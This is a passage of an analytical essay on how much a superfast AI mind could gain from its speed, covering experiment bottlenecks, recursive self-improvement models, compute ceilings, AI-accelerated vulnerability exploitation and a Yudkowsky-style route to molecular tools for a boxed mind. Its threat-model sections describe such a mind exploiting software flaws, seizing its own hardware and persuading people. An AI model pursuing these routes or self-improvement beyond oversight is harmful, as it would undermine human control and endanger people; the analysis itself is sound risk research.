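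But AlphaFold learned to do this from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured since the 1970s and shared in a public archive. A mind in 1970 could not have learned from these structures, however fast it thought, because almost none had been measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that the program mainly predicts a protein's final shape. Experiments still show in more detail how other molecules attach to it, which is essential for designing drugs.

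In the story, nanotechnology follows two days after the AI predicts protein structures. Researchers have had AlphaFold's predictions since 2021, and that nanotechnology hasn't appeared. This is only weak evidence for Kelly's view, because AlphaFold can't take the next step by itself, as the AI in the story would.

### A simulation in which only tests take time

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) simulated an agent that does research by testing hypotheses one at a time. It has 1,000 hypotheses, of which 900 are useless. It already knows ten of the others, and some become testable only after it has confirmed the ones they depend on. The agent's intelligence is its chance of deliberately picking the available hypothesis that brings the largest immediate gain, instead of picking at random.

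The perfect chooser needed an average of 9.4 units of time to make all the progress it could when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took 100. Both figures amount to about nine tests, so test length accounts for nearly all of the difference. The hypotheses also interacted more strongly in the slow version, but this seems to have made little difference to the perfect chooser.

In this model, only testing takes time. Choosing a hypothesis is instant, as if s were already infinite, so thinking faster would change nothing. If each test took a month, the perfect chooser would need about nine months whether it thought at human speed or a million times faster.

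When tests were slow, an agent that deliberately picked the best hypothesis nine times in ten finished almost nine times sooner than one that did so one time in ten. A fast mind could therefore benefit if thinking longer helped it choose better, but the simulation doesn't test whether thinking longer improves choices.

The result also depends on the assumption that nobody can shorten a test, which Luuk calls the model's strongest. Luuk accepts that a superintelligence might find quicker tests or check several hypotheses at once, but answers that someone would have to test any new method before relying on it, which also takes time. However, the mind would spend that time only once and save time on every later test. If proving a new test reliable took 300 units, and the new test took 10 units instead of 100, nine tests would take 390 units in all instead of about 900.

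Testing one hypothesis at a time is another severe restriction. The drug-screening machine that runs 1,536 experiments at once could test every hypothesis in the model in a single round if none depended on the others. The figure of 902 illustrates Kelly's argument well where research has to go one slow step at a time, but it doesn't show how much research is like that.

### A century of progress in a decade?

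MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In their simplest model, which counts only thinking, this takes roughly a 600-fold increase in the world's research effort over the decade. They round that up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for experiments that have to happen in order, such as drug trials, and for shortages of equipment and physical labour. The result is a 10,000-fold increase. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten millionfold, a thousand times more than that.

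That looks like a very comfortable margin, but it depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse combine the two with a formula that economists often use for labour and capital:

research effort = thinking^0.7 × (physical labour and equipment)^0.3

If thinking increases 10,000-fold and everything physical stays the same, research effort increases 631-fold, and more thinking would keep raising it without limit. Under Amdahl's law, if thinking takes up 70 per cent of the time, the speedup is 3.3, and more thinking can't raise it. The comparison is rough, because the 70 per cent is labour's share of research budgets, not of research time. But most of the disagreement between Kelly and his critics is over which formula applies, and so whether enough thinking can make up for a missing experiment.

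MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more conservative formula, in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount to the speed of progress. It represents a world where researchers run out of useful things to do while they wait for experiments. Under this formula, a ten-millionfold increase in effort makes progress only slightly more than ten times as fast, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

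Their century of progress is also an average across all technology. They think it could happen with no progress at all in medicine or particle physics, as long as fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. So their forecast could come true even if Kelly is right about cells and particle colliders.

The forecast assumes a vast number of AI researchers, so it is weak evidence about what one fast mind could do. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are about ten million human researchers. A mind at s = 10,000 matches the working hours of only 30,000 people, or 0.3 per cent of that workforce. To raise the world's research effort 600-fold by itself, it would need a speedup of about two billion. Counting hours understates what the fast mind can do in work where each thought depends on the last, but such work would have to be very common to close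 a gap that large.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei thinks that very intelligent AI would be limited by shortages of other things, much as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another, so a project such as a cancer cure may take a minimum amount of time that no intelligence can reduce. He also lists missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics.

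Amodei expects AI to have to wait for almost everything at first, but gradually to find ways around many of these delays. For example, it might learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator.

Amodei predicts that AI could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. By Amdahl's law, if waits for experiments stayed the same length, a tenfold speedup would be possible only if they now took up no more than a tenth of the total time. That share seems too small for biology, so his estimate must rely on the waits getting shorter.

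His main evidence is that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that many of them could have come earlier. He gives the example of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists now use to edit genes. He writes that researchers had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise what they could do with it. This overstates how much they had overlooked, because in the 1980s they knew only that some bacteria had odd repeated sequences in their DNA. An experiment first showed in 2007 that these sequences protect bacteria against viruses. A fast mind might have suggested that experiment much sooner, but it couldn't have been sure of the answer without running it.

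Speed is also only a small part of what Amodei imagines. The AI he describes would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and would run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei again said that powerful AI working with people could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. His company stands to profit if people believe this, but he also said that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and clinical trials "will still take time", although he expects AI to speed them up substantially. Even if AI cut a five-year trial to six months, a mind at s = 10,000 would wait 5,000 subjective years for the result.

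## Can a fast mind use its extra time to make itself smarter?

A mind that has to wait 5,000 subjective years for a trial result could spend some of that time improving itself. If it learned to think better as well as faster, it would be more than a speed superintelligence, and the objection that even a very fast dog wouldn't play chess would no longer apply. People who had prepared for an ordinary intellect running at high speed would then face one smarter than they were.

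Self-improvement can mean several things, though. Better chips would raise s. A more efficient program could also raise s, or free enough hardware to run extra copies, which would add throughput. Only a program that reasons or learns better would raise the quality of the mind's thinking. The oldest argument about self-improvement concerns only speed.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Hutter credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, who published it in 1985, and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years, while the engineers who designed them went on thinking at the same speed. Suppose AIs as capable as those engineers take over the work and run on the computers they design. Each doubling still takes two years of work. But after the first doubling, the AIs get through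 two years of work in one calendar year, so the second doubling takes a year, the third takes six months and the fourth takes three. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs are 1,024 times as fast, and a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. Infinitely many doublings would fit into the four years.

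Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a technological singularity. He doesn't expect a literal infinity, because the laws of physics probably limit how fast a computer can run. But he points out that today's computers are so far from those limits that merely approaching them would transform the world.

The argument works only if each doubling takes the same amount of work, but the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace. It also assumes that the two years consist entirely of thinking, but Hutter himself notes that someone has to manufacture the new computers.

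Suppose that building each generation of hardware takes half a year, however fast its designers think. Then

time for n doublings = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n/2 years

| Doublings | Speed reached | Thinking only | With half a year of building each time | Same delay, designers stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |
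| 5 | 32 | 3.9 years | 6.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4 years | 9 years | 25 years |
| 20 | about 1,000,000 | 4 years | 14 years | 50 years |

The AIs design the tenth generation in a day and a half, then wait six months for it. From then on, their speed doubles about twice a year and never becomes infinite. Six months is also an optimistic assumption, since a new chip factory takes several years to build.

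Nine years for a thousandfold speedup is still alarmingly quick, little more than a third of the time that human designers would need. The AIs might also find ways to build faster. If each generation took 10 per cent less time to build than the one before, the building times would add up to five years, and infinitely many doublings would again fit into a finite period, this time nine years. Any minimum building time would prevent this, but if that minimum were a day, the AIs' speed could still eventually double almost every day.

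Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a more general version of the delay. In this model, what matters is a reproduction number, R, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder the next improvement has become:

R = share of the gain that survives development × gain in research productivity ÷ increase in difficulty

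If an improvement could make research 3 per cent more productive, only half of that gain survives testing and training, and further progress becomes 1 per cent harder, then R is 1.5. Small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Even with very fast research, a small gain multiplies only by R in each development cycle. At R = 2 and a cycle of half a year, the gain doubles every six months, which matches the later rows of the table.

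In Burtsev's basic model, faster research speeds up progress without changing R. So a mind that thinks a million times faster would reach each improvement sooner, but its speed wouldn't determine whether the improvements built on each other. R can also drop below 1 as the remaining discoveries get harder.

### Changing the program instead of the chips

Hutter doubted that a simulated society could have an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, takes the possibility much more seriously, partly because better software has driven much of AI's progress and can be developed without building factories.

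In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson imagined a single AI researcher that writes three papers in three months and doubles the efficiency of its own program, so that two copies can run on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months, and progress accelerates even though the work has become harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

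A single mind that used the extra efficiency to run twice as fast would finish its papers at the same times as the two copies, or sooner if each paper built on the last. But in both cases, the doubling only produces more of the same thinking and doesn't make the researcher any cleverer.

Davidson reported that for image-recognition programs, the second doubling of efficiency had taken slightly less than twice the effort of the first. At that rate, self-improvement would just barely accelerate, but the data were very noisy and might not apply to a program that does research.

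To make the mind smarter, a developer would usually have to train a new model, which takes months. Davidson thinks this delay would slow progress but not stop it. If researchers had found ways to make training 10,000 times more efficient, they could shorten a training run from three months to one and still keep an efficiency gain of about 3,300 times. Many improvements, such as better prompts or tools, also need little or no retraining.

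Davidson considered the wait for experiments a stronger objection. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea for improving a model works until they train one with it, and large tests can take weeks or months. A two-week test would last about 380 subjective years at s = 10,000.

An emulated person might avoid some of this by adjusting their own simulated brain and testing the result, since these experiments would run as fast as the mind itself. At s = 10,000, a subjective month of memory tests and mathematics problems would take just over four minutes. But nobody knows which changes to a human brain would make someone substantially cleverer, and most random changes would presumably do harm. The person would also have to judge the result with the brain they had just altered, so a change that impaired their judgement might seem like a success.

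### Thirty copies, thirty times faster

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies of each employee joined their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for 900 times as much thinking in total. In this scenario, computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

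The researchers guessed that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster. Most thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments already had to wait for computing power, so having more people to design them wouldn't help enormously.

They did see ways to learn more from the same computers. The copies could catch subtle mistakes before an experiment started, watch it constantly and stop it once the answer was clear. They could also run many more small experiments, whose code often takes longer to write than to run. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested it only on small models could have rejected one of the field's most useful ideas.

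The interviewees disagreed about how much better people could get at choosing experiments. One thought that many people already chose well and that noisy results limited how much better anyone could be. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so a company that picked more of those could gain a lot.

Five people from Forethought's professional network are a small and probably optimistic sample. Their guesses also combine a thirtyfold speedup with a thirtyfold increase in numbers, so they overstate the effect of the speedup alone. Even so, people who expected rapid progress thought that 900 times as much thinking would make progress at most about 20 times as fast.

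### Does computing power set a ceiling?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines the objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

pace of progress = (½ × computing power^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Today's amounts of computing power and thinking are both set to 1, and ρ (rho) describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and computing power stays fixed, even infinite thinking can't raise the pace of progress above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace. At ρ = −1, the formula matches Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on thinking. As ρ approaches zero, the ceiling disappears, as in the formula MacAskill and Moorhouse used. The table shows how much faster progress would become.

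| ρ | 1,000 times as much thinking | 10,000 times as much | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 100 | none |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had used a value of about −0.4, taken from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion could end early. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case computing power would become a serious limit only after much progress.

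Davidson points out that the economic estimates come from companies that hired more workers, so they don't measure what happens when the same workers think faster or better. They also come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, which is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a 10,000-fold change. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model first, and factories have no equivalent. Each time researchers make their algorithms twice as efficient, they can also run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

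These are good reasons to doubt the low ceilings, but they don't show that the ceiling is high. Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, within a year and without new hardware, better software could produce the same gains as training with 100,000 times more computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily AI companies substitute computing power for researchers. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. For each 1 per cent fall in that relative price, the companies raised computing power per employee by about 2.6 per cent. Anything above 1 suggests that the two can readily replace each other, which would mean no ceiling.

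The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of the best models. Computing power had become cheaper per unit, but the price of an experiment close in size to the largest models had risen faster than wages. Their estimate fell to about −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without running more large experiments would add nothing.

The data can't settle which version is right. They cover 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Davidson gives a separate argument against that estimate. The world could run far fewer experiments near the size of the largest models at the end of the past decade than at the start,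 yet algorithms were still improving.

For one fast mind, the height of the ceiling may not matter much. If a mind at s = 10,000, with its 30,000 people's worth of working hours, joined a company with 3,000 researchers, the company would have eleven times as much thinking as before. By Davidson's formula, progress would then be 2.5 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 3.3 times as fast at ρ = 0. The fast mind might do somewhat better than that, because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, and a single mind wouldn't duplicate its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the loss from duplicated research in its model.

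### Gains that stay in the laboratory

Computing power for experiments is only one possible limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists human labour, computing power to run AI researchers, computing power to train the next model, and data.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that data is a constraint on self-improvement. In Reed's view, AIs improving themselves inside a data centre would get better and better at the tests available there, but most of the gain would not carry over to the outside world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

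Reed's first claim is that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI models learned to program partly because the internet has an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. A model can read every account of how someone raised money for a company or negotiated with an armed group and still have no record of the steps that worked, so being able to learn from far fewer examples wouldn't help it.

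Reed thinks simulation wouldn't fill the gap because the AIs couldn't check it. Reed cites a programming test on which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. If that can happen with code, a simulated election would be a much less reliable guide to a real one. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a product that no company has offered them.

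The obvious reply is that the AIs could improve their ability to learn, then learn everything else quickly once they had access to the world. Forethought argues that a learning method that needs few examples would very likely carry over to real tasks, and that the AIs would have some real tasks to test it on. Reed answers that they couldn't tell which learning method was better without testing them on a wide range of real problems.

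Forethought's argument seems stronger. People learn skills that nobody tested them on as children, and mathematics, programming and games already offer a fairly wide range of problems with reliable answers. But Reed is right that a better learner still needs something to learn from. If a skill takes 500 hours of practice with real people, or about three weeks without a break, thinking faster won't shorten that time, though a smarter mind might need only 50 hours.

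Reed's argument applies less to a mind that begins with a professional's knowledge than to a model that has only read about the world, because the mind has already practised at least one job. It would probably improve most in subjects where it can check its own answers, and could easily overestimate how much it had improved at handling people.

### Forty-five times the code, twice the progress

AI companies now use AI to improve AI, which offers some evidence about how much extra thinking helps. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks only about twice as fast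 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had sent staff to work at the company for eleven weeks.

That figure is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3. It got 1.9 from Anthropic's own combined index of test results, but 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

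A bottleneck is a poor explanation for the gap between 45 and 2, even though the arithmetic fits. By Amdahl's law, making half of a job 45 times as fast makes the whole job 1.96 times as fast. But if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, Anthropic would have had little use for 45 times as much code.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what such a rise might mean when Anthropic's figure was still eight times. If researchers had spent half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, eight times as much code would make each researcher about √8, or 2.8, times as productive. Research also depends on computing power, so Kwa used a rough formula for the overall effect:

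pace of research = researcher output^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power unchanged, that gives 1.8 times the pace. By the same steps, 45 times as much code gives 6.7 times the researcher output and 2.8 times the pace. If coding is a poor substitute for other research work, Kwa's model gives only 3.7 times the output and about twice the pace. This is close to METR's estimate, without assuming a hard limit.

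The true effect could be even smaller, because much of the new code may have little value. Kwa notes that AI may use more lines than a person for the same task, and that people now ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. So part of the gap between 45 and 2 may exist because lines of code are a poor measure of research.

It is also unclear how much of the doubling came from AI. Bot Mutiny gives METR's guess as about 80 per cent. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy them more of it, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share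 below half. If so, the extra thinking helped partly because the researchers also got more chips.

None of these figures measures serial speed. An engineer can run many AI agents at once, and the agents of late 2026 are more capable than those of 2024, so the code count also reflects the number and quality of agents. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a more relevant estimate: AI has made engineering work about 1.6 times as fast. The resulting gain in AI progress is only 15 to 20 per cent, because progress also depends on experiments, larger training runs and data.

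According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. That is a warning about AI companies, which can buy more chips as their models improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), argues that AI must not improve itself without human oversight while researchers are still unsure how to make it reliably do what people intend.

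Unlike an AI company, a lone fast mind starts with no spare chips. It would have to earn the money to rent them or take them from the hardware it runs on. If its speed fell in proportion to the hardware it gave up, and the formula Kwa used applied to its research, a mind at s = 10,000 would improve fastest by giving 45 per cent of its hardware to experiments, which would cut its speed to 5,500.

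## Where can a fast mind act at its own pace?

A mind that wanted more chips could rent some from a cloud company within minutes. If no company had any to spare, the mind might have to wait years for someone to build a new factory. At s = 10,000, it would experience five minutes as about five weeks and two years as 20,000 years. So how much a fast mind gains from its speed depends on which part of the world it is dealing with.

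The table puts some common steps in order of response time. The factory figures come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* by Denain and Rivière (2026), a report for Epoch AI. The time for a DNA order is one that some laboratories advertised in 2008, and the other times are round numbers. The last column assumes that each step needs 100 hours of thought, and shows the speedup at which the thinking takes as long as the waiting:

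break-even speed = hours of thought ÷ hours of waiting

Past this speed, by Amdahl's law, no further speedup can make the step more than twice as fast.

| Step | Response time | Subjective wait at s = 10,000 | Break-even speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a nearby computer | 1 millisecond | 10 seconds | 360 million |
| Answer from a computer on another continent | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 3.6 million |
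| Card payment | 2 seconds | 5.6 hours | 180,000 |
| Colleague's reply to a message | 1 hour | 14 months | 100 |
| Next-day delivery | 1 day | 27 years | 4 |
| Laboratory order for DNA | 3 days | 82 years | 1.4 |
| Car factory in Shanghai | 8 months | 6,700 years | below 1 |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | at least 20,000 years | below 1 |

If a step takes 100 hours of human thought and an hour's wait for a colleague's reply, a person needs 101 hours and a mind 100 times faster needs two. At 10,000 times human speed, the step takes an hour and 36 seconds, and at a million times it takes about half a minute less. Designing a factory takes far more than 100 hours of thought, but even if it took 100,000, a mind only 17 times faster than a person would finish the thinking in about the eight months it takes to build the factory.

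A mind at s = 1,000,000 would find computer networks slow. It would wait 28 subjective hours for an answer from another continent and 17 minutes for one from a nearby computer. Engineers can't shorten the longer wait much, because even light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres and back. A mind that fast would want to keep everything it needed on its own machine.

### Software flaws and the people who fix them

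Software is the clearest example of work a fast mind could do at its own pace. It could read a program, change it, run it and see the result on one computer, often without asking anyone. Many tests finish in milliseconds, which a mind at s = 10,000 would experience as tens of seconds, though some programs are slow to test.

The best statistics on speed in this domain come from computer security, where attackers try to use a flaw in a program before its owners fix it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2018, attackers who used a flaw began doing so, on average, 63 days after its fix came out. By 2024 they began an average of one day before the fix, and in 2025 an estimated seven days before it. A few attacks that began months before a fix could lower this average a lot, so a typical flaw may not follow the same schedule.

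Defenders have been getting slower at fixing security flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises Verizon's latest yearly report on security breaches, which covers the twelve months to October 2025. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43 days, and 43 days is nearly 1,200 subjective years at s = 10,000. Organisations had completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on an official US list of those attackers already use, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. Verizon attributes the slowdown to the growing number of flaws, which makes it harder to decide what to fix first.

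Most of the advantage these delays give a fast attacker is also available to a slow one. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours of work to learn how to use a flaw, and the victim installs the fix 43 days after the flaw becomes public. An attacker who works at human speed without a break has 41 days to spare. At s = 10 the attacker gains another day and a half, and raising s to 10,000 adds less than four hours.

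Speed would matter much more if defenders were quick. If the victim's computers installed the fix automatically within an hour, the human attacker would be too late, and so would the attacker at s = 10, who needs four hours. The attacker at s = 10,000 would still be in time, needing only 14 seconds.

Preparation can also save time without any faster thinking. Criminal groups often specialise, so that one group breaks in and another takes over. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) of Google's security firm Mandiant reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that, during the break-in, the first group increasingly sets up what the second will need. Mandiant does not think AI directly caused 2025's breaches, and it attributes most of them to ordinary human and organisational failures.

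AI has had a larger effect in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find flaws and how quickly attackers use them. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws made public this year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

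People can't fix software flaws nearly as fast as AI now finds them. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow, since maintainers normally get 90 days, but it said progress was now limited by how fast people could check, report and repair the flaws.

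This is the company's account of its own product. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders would need to check its data. But a later tally of Anthropic's records by the security firm VulnCheck, cited by Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI Metric*, supports the point about fixes. It lists 26,153 findings, 2,096 reports to maintainers and 202 fixes.

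Companies fixed their own programs much faster than open-source projects did. Business customers used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because the companies could change their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers. So a software change can take minutes or weeks, depending on whether anyone else has to agree to it.

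Rushing has drawbacks too. Hendrix and Faler write that failures hit Microsoft, the American aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and others in the week before their article, which suggests that hurried fixes were breaking things. A fast mind could write a fix in seconds and might test it thoroughly on its own copy of the program. But it would have to wait like anyone else to learn how the fix behaved on thousands of differently configured computers.

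Defenders can sometimes protect a system without fixing it. After researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, some operators took their sites offline, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026). Taking a site offline is expensive, but an operator can do it in minutes without understanding the flaw.

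Although these figures reflect numbers and skill as well as speed, they suggest that a fast mind would find many weaknesses in the world's software and have plenty of time to use them. Once inside a computer, it could read, copy or delete data almost at once. It could move physical things only if the computer controlled them, and only as fast as they could move.

### Conversation at sixty bits a second

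People respond more slowly than computers but much faster than factories. Lawrence (2017), a machine-learning researcher, cites an estimate in *Living Together* that people talk or read at no more than about 60 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Computers exchange billions of bits per second. Lawrence calculates that they communicate about a hundred million times faster than people, though the rounder figures in the paper's table give ten million.

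Lawrence measures how isolated a mind is by its *embodiment factor*:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ rate of communication

Lawrence roughly estimates the embodiment factor, the ratio of computing power to communication rate, at 10 for a desktop computer and 10¹⁶ for a person. People can therefore share only a tiny part of what goes on in their heads. Speeding up a person ten thousand times would multiply their computing power by 10⁴, but someone listening at ordinary speed could take in no more than before. In conversation with humans, the fast mind would have an embodiment factor of 10²⁰, making it ten thousand times as isolated as we are from each other.

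A fast mind wouldn't have this problem with machines. A person thinking 10,000 times faster than normal could read 600,000 bits per second, which an ordinary internet connection can easily supply. A connection of a billion bits per second would be fast enough up to a speedup of about 17 million times. A fast mind using a distant computer would therefore notice the delay before each answer long before it noticed a limit on download speed.

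A fast mind on the phone with a human would receive one bit about every three subjective minutes, and a ten-minute call would last 69 subjective days. If they took turns speaking for 15 seconds each, the mind would get only 20 turns, however cleverly it planned them.

It could prepare each of those 20 replies thoroughly, because it would have nearly 42 hours to think while the other person spoke for 15 seconds. But most calls wouldn't require such a high speed. If a skilled negotiator could find the best reply with an hour's thought, a mind at s = 240 could find it in the 15 seconds that the other person was speaking.

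Bits per second also understate how much people who understand each other can convey in a few words. Lawrence retells a scene described by the screenwriter Beau Willimon, in which a man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence. He knows her mother has been seriously ill, and he goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows what has happened. The sound carries almost no information in the technical sense, but it means so much to her because each of them already has a detailed picture of the other.

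A fast mind could spend subjective years building such a picture of someone from their letters, interviews and posts, then choose its few words carefully. That could make it unusually persuasive. But it could learn whatever the writing left out only at the other person's speed, like Vinge's prisoner getting to know a guard.

A fast mind also can't make the other person read or decide any faster. At four words a second, someone needs more than six hours to read a 90,000-word contract, which is about seven subjective years for a mind at s = 10,000. A committee that has to meet about the contract would take much longer.

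### Would a fast mind build faster tools first?

Yudkowsky thinks a fast mind would soon stop depending on slow tools. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), he says it is a failure of imagination to think such a mind isn't much of a threat because it can affect the world only as fast as its hands or machines move. Human hands take seconds to do things, but no law of nature requires that pace, and basic interactions between molecules take far less than a billionth of a second.

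His main example is molecular nanotechnology, which means building things by using molecule-sized machines to place molecules precisely. He cites a 1992 analysis by Drexler of molecular manipulators that could carry out more than a million operations per second. For a mind at s = 1,000,000, such a tool would do about one operation per subjective second, roughly the pace of a person's hands. At s = 10,000, it would do a hundred operations per subjective second, so the mind would not have to wait for it.

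Yudkowsky imagines a human civilization locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its people would put all their creativity into finding the shortest way to build faster arms outside. He expects a fast mind to do the same. Molecular tools would appeal to it because they are quick and could build copies of themselves from atoms, which are plentiful and identical.

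The route he sketches is much like the one Kelly argued against. The mind would send orders to commercial laboratories, leading to a crude first molecular machine that helps build better ones. Some laboratories at the time advertised a 72-hour turnaround, and he guesses that the process might take about a week once the mind could design suitable molecules. After that, things would happen at the mind's pace instead of ours. He stresses that this is only the route he could imagine, and that a mind with thousands of subjective years to think might find a better one.

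I think the general point is right. A fast mind would have every reason to look for quicker tools, and the slowness of today's tools doesn't prove that all tools must be slow. But the mind has to make the first fast tool with slow ones. Suppose the first tool takes a time B to make, and each later tool takes a fraction r of the time needed for the one before. As with Solomonoff's doublings, even an endless series then takes only a finite time:

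total time = B ÷ (1 − r)

If each tool takes half as long to build as the one before, the whole series takes twice as long as the first tool. If each takes a tenth as long, the series takes about 1.1 times as long as the first. So if the first tool takes a week, the series takes at most two weeks, but if the first takes ten years, the series takes between 11 and 20 years. Making the later tools even faster would save little, because the first would still take ten years.

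Yudkowsky's timeline is only a week because it allows for only about two laboratory orders, one after the other. If the first design failed, the mind would need another order, and a hundred failures in a row would add 300 days. It could save time by ordering many designs at once, but only if it could guess in advance what might go wrong. Otherwise it would have to wait for experiments.

The speedup also matters less than the orders. A century of design work takes less than an hour at s = 1,000,000 and nearly four days at s = 10,000. The slower mind would need about 11 days instead of a week, if everything else in the story worked.

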